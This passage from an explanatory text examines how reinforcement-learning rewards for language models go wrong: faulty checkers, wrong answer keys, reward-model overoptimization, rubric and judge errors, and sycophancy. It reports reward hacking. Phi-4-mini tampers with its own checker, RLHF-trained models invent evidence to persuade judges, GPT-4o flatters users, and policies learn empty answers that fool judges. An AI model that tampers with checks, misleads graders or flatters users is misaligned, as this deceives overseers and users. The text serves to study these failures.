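Egashira's team planted its errors, but models also find loopholes that nobody put there. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must work out the rule behind some labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels without finding a rule, and one did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard problems. When researchers trained a model against a checker of this kind, its measured reward and true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps, but a stricter checker prevented this.

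Some loopholes do no such damage. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted a fair number of wrong programs. Training with these tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and wrong programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. Perhaps the bugs the tests missed were too varied for the model to learn to repeat.

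A model that can alter its own checker has a much more general loophole. In one experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini tried tampering with the check early on, failed, and went back to ordinary problem solving for a while. It then tried again with more success. Eventually it tampered with the check in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Adding more tests wouldn't have helped, since the model could change those too.

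### When the key repeats the model's own mistakes

A checker can also be wrong because its answer key contains wrong answers. Shao and colleagues, who improved Qwen models with random rewards, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made up of the model's own wrong answers. It came within 5 per cent of a model trained on correct answers, which suggested that the key's accuracy hardly mattered.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that key and found that many of its "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed these problems, 16.4 per cent of the total, and trained a model on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers,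 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other competitions. Rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required box worked about as well as training it on the remaining wrong answers.

The formula for $J$ helps explain this. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and the key contains that wrong answer. The checker rejects every right answer, so FNR is 1. It accepts half of the wrong answers, so FPR is 0.5 and $J$ is $-0.5$. Training on this question will make the right answer rarer. The model can still learn from thousands of such questions to finish its working and box its answer, which would explain why the trained model scored above the untrained one on a single attempt. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

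Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test using each model's most common wrong answer as the answer key. Qwen models improved on new questions even when almost all of the key's answers were wrong, while Llama models mostly learned the wrong answers. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do much worse than it would have with a correct key.

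Zhu and Kang also tried an answer key of random numbers, and the model ended up performing well below where it had started. This is harder to explain, since the model should learn almost nothing from a key that matches almost none of its answers. Perhaps the accidental matches caused the decline. Zhu and Kang trained with groups of 16 attempts, and a single match in such a group has an advantage of about $+3.9$, so GRPO would have strongly reinforced the few answers that matched by chance.

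Lv's result looks very different from Zhu and Kang's, but they studied different kinds of error. Lv's team chose which questions to reverse without looking at the answers, so the harmful updates on those questions cancelled most of the helpful updates on the others but left about a fifth of the signal. An answer key made from the model's own mistakes consistently rewards errors the model already tends to make. Egashira's trigger words are worse still, because the model can make the checker fail at any time by writing them. Wilson and colleagues found the same difference between reversing rewards at random and reversing them by length.

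Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are a poor model of real checkers, which usually apply the same rule every time. They also tested the effect of ordinary human errors by training models to turn questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. They found that 372 of 600 examples (62 per cent) from BIRD, a widely used dataset, needed correcting. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

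Trainers can adjust rewards for random errors if they know the error rates. Cai and colleagues subtract FPR from each reward and divide by $J$. With the language-model checker from earlier, an accepted answer would then earn about $+1.32$ and a rejected one $-0.67$, which averages out to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. They had some success with a related method even when the errors depended on the format of the answer. But when Zhu and Kang tried that method on answer keys that were half wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Average error rates don't show which answers in the key are wrong, so somebody has to check them.

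### Faults in trusted benchmarks

Developers also use answer keys and tests to measure finished models, and some of the best-known ones turned out to contain many errors. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, after trying to remove tasks that were impossible to complete. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer recommended the benchmark.

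The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause lay in the models or the tasks. It examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6 per cent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected working solutions. These flawed tasks made up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that completed every task correctly might score no more than about 84 per cent.

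OpenAI was also worried that models had seen the tasks and their solutions during training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other working solutions, so above a certain point, a higher score may mean that the model remembers more of the original solutions.

OpenAI suggested using SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

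Reference answers have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical working in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong.

Errors like these are hard to notice while models are weak. Suppose 10 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that gets 5 per cent of the problems right will disagree with the key almost everywhere, but the model will be right and the key wrong in only about one disagreement in 200. If a later model gets 90 per cent right, that will be true of nearly half the disagreements. Reviewing a strong model's disagreements with the key is therefore a good way to find mistakes in the key, though people still have to decide which answer is right.

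Benchmarks of formal proofs avoid wrong answer keys but can contain wrong statements. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five such benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were impossible to prove, which lowers a model's score unfairly. Others were vacuous, meaning true for a trivial reason. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist. Someone who meant to write "odd" would have a verified theorem that doesn't apply to odd primes.

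Translating ordinary questions into Lean by machine adds further mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that only 84.5 per cent of the answers one such system accepted were right.

### What right-or-wrong grading leaves out

A checker can mark every answer correctly and still encourage a model to guess when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests reward guessing. A right answer usually gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get nothing. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of correctly guessing the year a village school opened, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance scores 0.

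Taking away a point for each wrong answer changes this. The guess is then worth $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so the model does better by saying that it doesn't know. More generally, if the penalty is $c$ and the chance of being right is $p$, a guess is worth

$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75 per cent sure.

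Right-or-wrong rewards have the same effect in training. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are "I don't know" and the eighth is a guess. If the guess is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about $+2.65$ and gives each of the honest answers about $-0.38$. If the guess is wrong, all eight get a reward of zero and nothing changes. Guessing therefore sometimes scores higher than "I don't know" and never scores lower.

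Kalai and colleagues argue that errors first appear in pretraining, because the patterns in a model's training text don't always distinguish true statements from false ones. But they believe that grading keeps the errors from going away, and they want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for false statements. This seems right, given how developers compare models. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses the rest with a 20 per cent chance of success and scores 68, while the second answers "I don't know" and scores 60. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer would leave the second on 60 and reduce the first to 36.

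Penalties for wrong answers are harder to use in training. A model that starts with a 20 per cent chance of being right on every question might learn to say "I don't know" every time. All its rollouts would then get the same reward, and it would stop learning before it improved. Developers could wait to introduce penalties until the model is right more often, or ask it for probabilities and reward accurate ones. They would also have to decide how large the penalty should be, since a wrong guess about a film's release date does little harm but a wrong guess about the dose of a drug could kill someone.

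## What can replace a checker in training?

When a woman asks a language model how to persuade her father to stop driving, neither she nor the model's developers have an answer key to check the reply against. Reinforcement learning still needs a number for every rollout. Developers can get it from people's preferences, a written list of criteria, another language model's verdict, or an answer that somebody already trusts. All of these bring in information from outside the model, but some of that information isn't about whether the answer is right.

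### Turning choices into rewards

Few people could mark hundreds of answers out of 100 and keep to the same scale all day. Choosing the better of two answers is easier, so RLHF usually starts from pairs. The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. The standard method assumes that if answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, a rater will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

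The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if higher by 3, it is 95 per cent. Training penalises the reward model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If it scored A at 2 and B at 1 but the rater chose B, the penalty is about 1.3, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

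Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A high reward doesn't mean that an answer is right, because both answers in a pair may be wrong. The formula also puts everyone's taste on one scale. If 73 per cent of raters prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, the blunt reply gets a reward one point higher, and a policy that only maximises the reward will be blunt with everybody.

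### When more training makes the answers worse

A reward model is a proxy for human raters, and optimising a policy too strongly against it can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

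They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the same measure of drift that appears in the RLHF objective. The gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

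where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question and then tested it with up to 60,000, which it predicted well. That is a less drastic test than it sounds, because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$ and only went from about 2.4 to 3.2.

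Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier study gave no explicit law for how results depend on the number of comparisons, which is probably what a developer paying raters would most want to know. In Gao's experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't raise the peak. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that other training settings might give different results.

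Gao and colleagues concluded that simple random noise in the reward model's scores couldn't fully explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing the answers with the highest scores then selects for luck as well as quality, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise wouldn't make the gold score fall. The reward model must also have made errors that the policy could find and repeat, like the errors that did the most damage in faulty programmatic checkers.

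Length is a likely example. If raters often prefer the longer of two short answers, a reward model may learn to give extra credit for length, and training will keep making the policy's answers longer long after they have become tedious. Developers can train the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with this approach, even after correcting for length.

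These experiments may understate the problem. They measured only how far a copy departs from the gold model, which was right by definition, but real raters can also prefer a wrong answer.

### Approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what happens when raters prefer wrong answers. They trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories and defend those answers. They paid people to judge the results without telling them which came from before the training and which from after. The judges had three minutes for each story question, though a typical story takes about 15 minutes to read.

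Training with two different reward models raised the judges' approval of answers about the stories by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in either task. The share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and their faulty programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

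Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, so these models couldn't have identified the right answers. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story, and for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, that didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

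When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the programming result still stands to some extent, although the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

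Wen's experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it shows what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts. A model can then get more reward by sounding right, even if being right wouldn't increase its reward. The corrected experiment doesn't contradict this, because its reward model could look at the story. Someone rating medical advice without knowing how the patient fared is more like the reward model in the original experiment.

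### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

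OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 0.14 points higher overall. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

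OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't report an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the explanation is plausible, because a paid rater usually compares answers to a stranger's question, while a user rates an answer about, say, her own business plan, and may well give a thumbs-up to one that praises it. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

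Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results. The user trial couldn't have been much protection, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the training, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on such ratings. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the users in a trial are happy.

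Having a language model grade answers instead of users doesn't remove the problem. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on another model's grades may learn to flatter, praise their own answers and write more than necessary.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A teacher marking essays on the causes of a war may use a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model in medicine and science. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote about seven or eight criteria on average, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model, the judge, then decided which criteria each rollout met.

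The simplest reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the rollout meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric with just one criterion, "the answer matches the key", gives the ordinary reward from RLVR.

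One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, mentions the patient's details and then recommends all 780 units at once, about five times the recommended starting dose, would still score about 0.32. If the judge also gave credit for the working, it would score 0.45. GRPO would reinforce this answer whenever the other attempts at the question scored lower.

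Partial credit can also be useful. If a prompt makes eight demands and no rollout meets them all, a pass-or-fail reward is always zero and the model learns nothing. Dash and colleagues analysed the trade-offs of partial credit in the same study in which their model learned to approve its own work. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to $1/4$, while the average of $K$ verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. With eight criteria, the typical random error therefore falls from as much as 0.5 to at most 0.18. But averaging doesn't help if the judge is too lenient about everything, and it makes an incomplete answer look partly successful. With a separate judge, the study's checklists improved a model's score by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check.

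Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10, without adding up weights. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this raised the trained model's score by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31 per cent gain would take a score of 24 to about 31.

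A smaller experiment helps show where the improvement came from. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after training on other HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge used | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
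| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each helped by about eight points, and both together helped by twelve. The rubric the model wrote unaided may simply have made the judge more careful, much as people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons against an answer.

The smaller gain, on GPQA, is more trustworthy than the one on HealthBench because GPQA has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded the finished models on HealthBench and had also given the rewards in training, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Rubrics can also be combined with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which a model did better with keys for some questions and rubrics for the open-ended ones than with either alone.

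### A careless judge and an incomplete rubric

A model can earn an undeserved reward because the judge applies the marking rubric incorrectly, or because the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for invented facts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rewards from GPT-4o-mini for some copies and from the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B for the others. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between their marks and the rewards had to come from the training judge.

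To see what the training was teaching, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had begun to accept since the last check and measured the share that all three other models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only about 10 per cent of medical criteria, so its error rate then would have given little warning of this. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share was much lower, at 15 to 21 per cent in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

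The judges made ordinary mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that got only the general topic right. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

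Developers can't always afford to have three leading models grade answers throughout a training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the same model with and without the rubric. The more the model had learned to meet the rubric's requirements, the smaller the difference. This measure closely followed the three models' scores and stopped improving at about the same time, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

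Even with the better judge, the rubrics caused problems. The researchers had the three leading models compare the medical model's answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4 per cent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

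About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor. Less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. A model can satisfy such a rubric by writing more, and the answers did become longer and contain more false claims. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because someone writing criteria for an answer about headaches can list the symptoms it should mention but not every false thing it might say. Gunjal and colleagues had met the same difficulty, since removing the pitfalls from their rubrics did not change the trained model's score.

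The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each combination only once and found only a correlation between the lopsided rubrics and the worse answers. The rubric-free verdicts also came from language models, which may penalise long answers more than patients would, but length alone wouldn't explain the increase in false claims. The result also makes the 31 per cent gain on HealthBench harder to interpret, because HealthBench's own criteria give about three-quarters of their weight to what an answer contains.

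*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a response that follows a standard template is less certain to be rewarded. This may discourage some box-ticking, but it can't penalise a false claim if no criterion in the full rubric does.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Language models that act as judges can make much cruder mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhao's team, in which judges compared answers to a known correct one. The researchers submitted answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6 per cent of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent. GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, 6.0 per cent. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Reasoning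 seems to help, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

A person reading the answers would notice this at once, but nobody reads most of the rollouts in a training run. When Zhao's team trained a policy with a judge that had this weakness, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit a blank answer.

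This can happen so fast partly because GRPO gives a large advantage to a rare success. If an empty answer is the only attempt that passes on a hard question, training reinforces it strongly. An empty answer is also much easier for the model to repeat than a page of correct algebra, because it is only a few tokens long and, unlike a lucky guess, works on other questions too.

Developers can test a judge with empty answers before using it and remove obvious cases with a simple program. Subtler failures are harder to test for in advance because the answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong one's. Researchers haven't yet measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning, but the result is worrying because training is meant to make the model stronger.

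A judge can still be very useful when it has a good reference answer and only needs to decide whether two answers agree. Most language models can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", which a program that compares characters can't do. The judge can rely on the reference answer for the rest of the medical knowledge it needs. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained such a judge with 7 billion parameters, using reference answers from many subjects. With its help, a model of the same size outperformed one ten times larger by 8.6 per cent.

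### Rewards from the probability of a good answer

If developers have a reference answer, they can also train a model without a judge. The model writes its reasoning for a question, then the training program appends the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward. VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO are methods of this kind.

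Suppose the question is why ice floats and the reference answer is "because water expands when it freezes". If the working has established that a kilogram of ice takes up more room than a kilogram of water, the reference answer becomes more likely to follow. If the working has turned to the saltiness of the sea, the answer becomes less likely. No program has to recognise every correct phrasing, and the reward varies continuously with the answer's likelihood, so working that makes partial progress gets some reward.

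Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced JEPO in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. The model can reach a reference answer $y^*$ to a question $x$ through many different pieces of working $z$, and one would like to raise the total probability of getting there. The logarithm of that total is hard to estimate from a few samples, so JEPO raises a quantity that can never exceed it:

$$\ln\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\;\ge\;\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\ln\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

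This is Jensen's inequality, the J in the method's name. If two pieces of working are equally likely and lead to the reference answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the left side is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$ and the right side is about $-0.92$. They are equal only when every piece of working leads to the answer with the same probability. The right side is an average over separate pieces of working, so a few rollouts are enough to estimate it.

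On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as RLVR. It also worked on written proofs, which RLVR couldn't use because no simple program can compare them with a reference proof. On proofs, JEPO did better than RLVR trained on the checkable part of the data, but the tests measured how closely the model's output matched the reference proof or the probability the model assigned to it. Training was designed to increase similar measures, so these results don't establish that the model's own proofs were valid.

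A valid proof can look nothing like the reference. Pythagoras's theorem has dozens of proofs, and working that leads to one of them may make the others less likely, so good working can get a low reward. The method suits questions with one right answer that people can phrase in several ways, but it seems much less suitable for the woman with the stubborn father, who could take any of several good approaches.

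These methods still depend on knowledge from outside the model, even though the model supplies the probability. Without the reference answer, training could only reward the model for assigning high probability to its own answer, which is the confidence reward that made other models collapse. If the reference answer wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training will reward whatever reasoning leads to Sydney.

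Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, replaced the reference answer with a second model. The reward is high when the second model assigns high probability to the first model's answer. Small models improved at following ordinary instructions, and two LLM judges preferred the trained version to the original in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons. Some of the improvement had little to do with the second model's knowledge. When the second model's parameters were random, the trained version still won 55.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 70.0 per cent for one of the best non-random second models.

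Gorbett and Shirazi also write that their method matches training on people's preferences, but their model narrowly lost to the preference-trained version, winning 44 per cent of comparisons. They acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising an answer is, not whether it is correct. A second model can correct mistakes that only the first one makes, such as giving "bonjour" as the French for "good evening", but not a popular misconception that both learned from the same web pages.

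### What comes from outside

The table shows what each method takes from outside the model and who supplies it. In the experiments described here, people gave their input before training began. Any new judgments during training came from another model, so no person could mark down a new kind of bad answer if the policy started to write one.

| Substitute for a checker | What it takes from outside the model | Who supplies it | Fresh information during training |
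|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Choices between pairs of answers | Raters | None beyond the reward model's predictions |
| Users' ratings | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down on earlier conversations | Users, about their own questions | None, unless developers collect new ratings |
| Rubric from a reference answer | A trusted answer, the criteria and a verdict on each | An expert or stronger model, a model that writes the rubric, and a judge | The judge's verdicts |
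| Rubric without a reference answer | The criteria and a verdict on each | Other language models | The judge's verdicts |
| LLM judge alone | An overall verdict | Another language model | The judge's verdicts |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | A trusted answer and a verdict on whether the two agree | Whoever wrote the answer, and a judge | The judge's verdicts |
| Probability of a reference answer | The text of a trusted answer | Whoever wrote the answer | None |
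| Probability under a second model | How unsurprising the answer is | Another language model | The second model's probabilities |

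## How can a system learn when the outcome comes late?

Many questions that have no answer key today will have an answer eventually. For example, a lawyer who takes on a case might wait two years for the jury's verdict. Until then, she has to handle other cases without knowing whether her approach works. If she loses, she may not know why. The mistake could have been her choice of witnesses, her opening speech or her decision to turn down a settlement. Or she may have made no mistake, since a strong case can lose because of an unlucky choice of jury.

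The delay, the uncertainty about what caused the result, and the luck in any single result are separate difficulties. With a faster court, a lawyer would wait less but still wouldn't know which of hundreds of decisions affected the verdict. Taking on more cases would average out the luck with juries, but each verdict would take just as long.

### Correcting each estimate by the next

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier acts caused a result. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind Tesauro's backgammon program, deals with it by correcting each estimate of the final result by the next one:

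$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimate at stage $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. At the last stage, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Suppose the lawyer thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning when she first meets her client. She raises her estimate to 70 per cent when she finds an eyewitness, then lowers it to 30 when the witness contradicts himself in court. She loses the case. The table shows how the rule changes her estimates for future cases of the same kind, with $\alpha=0.5$.

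| Stage | Old estimate | Next estimate or result | Difference | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.65 |
| Eyewitness found | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Eyewitness contradicts himself | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

If she had waited for the verdict and moved every estimate halfway towards zero, she would have ended with 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15. She would then have been much more pessimistic about every new client, although nothing had gone wrong at the first meeting. Temporal-difference learning instead attributes the largest share of the error to her confidence in the eyewitness. The three differences add up to −0.60, the gap between her first estimate and the result, so the method divides the whole error among the stages.

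The method also reduces the effect of luck. If she wins 30 per cent of cases in which the eyewitness contradicts himself, a single verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) typically differs from that average by about 0.46. An estimate that averages 100 such verdicts is typically off by 0.046, so correcting the earlier stages with it adds about a tenth as much noise as correcting them with one verdict.

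But the later estimate may be wrong. Suppose juries forgive a muddled eyewitness half the time, but the lawyer still believes the figure is 30 per cent. In each of her next ten cases, the eyewitness contradicts himself and the two sides settle before a verdict. Each case moves her estimate for "eyewitness found" halfway towards 30 per cent, and after ten it is almost exactly there. Her two estimates now agree, so the rule stops changing them, though both are too low. Her pessimism may also lead her to accept poor settlements, which prevent the verdicts that could correct it.

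Real outcomes take time to affect the estimates for early stages. Suppose all three estimates start at 0.5 and the lawyer wins three cases in a row. The first win raises only the last estimate, to 0.75. The second begins to raise the middle one. The first estimate doesn't move until the third win, and then only to about 0.56. Some versions of the method, including Tesauro's, pass part of each correction further back at once, but these versions still need real outcomes. At ten trials a year, the lawyer would need 20,000 years to get as much practice as TD-Gammon got from 200,000 games.

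GRPO keeps no estimates of this kind and relies on many rollouts to separate useful steps from useless ones. That is reasonable when a program can check thousands of answers in an hour, but it would be a very slow way to learn which steps in a legal argument persuade juries.

### Measuring something sooner

Researchers often shorten the wait by measuring a surrogate, a short-term result used in place of the long-term one. Cancer trials, for example, may measure tumour size because finding out how long patients live would take years.

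In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for whether a surrogate is good enough. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person had should tell us nothing more about the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write this as

$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

where $W$ is the treatment, $Y$ the long-term outcome, $S$ the surrogates and $X$ what we knew about the person beforehand. The symbol after $W$ means "is independent of". If two drugs shrink a tumour equally and one of them also damages the heart, tumour size fails the test, because a patient's prospects depend on which drug did the shrinking.

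One short-term measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome. They use an experiment to find how the treatment changes the short-term measures, and older records to find how those measures relate to the long-term outcome. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one 0.3 points higher. The index then predicts, years before the students graduate, that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by $4\times0.5+2\times0.3=2.6$ percentage points.

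The prediction relies on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the measured surrogates. Finally, the relationship between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment.

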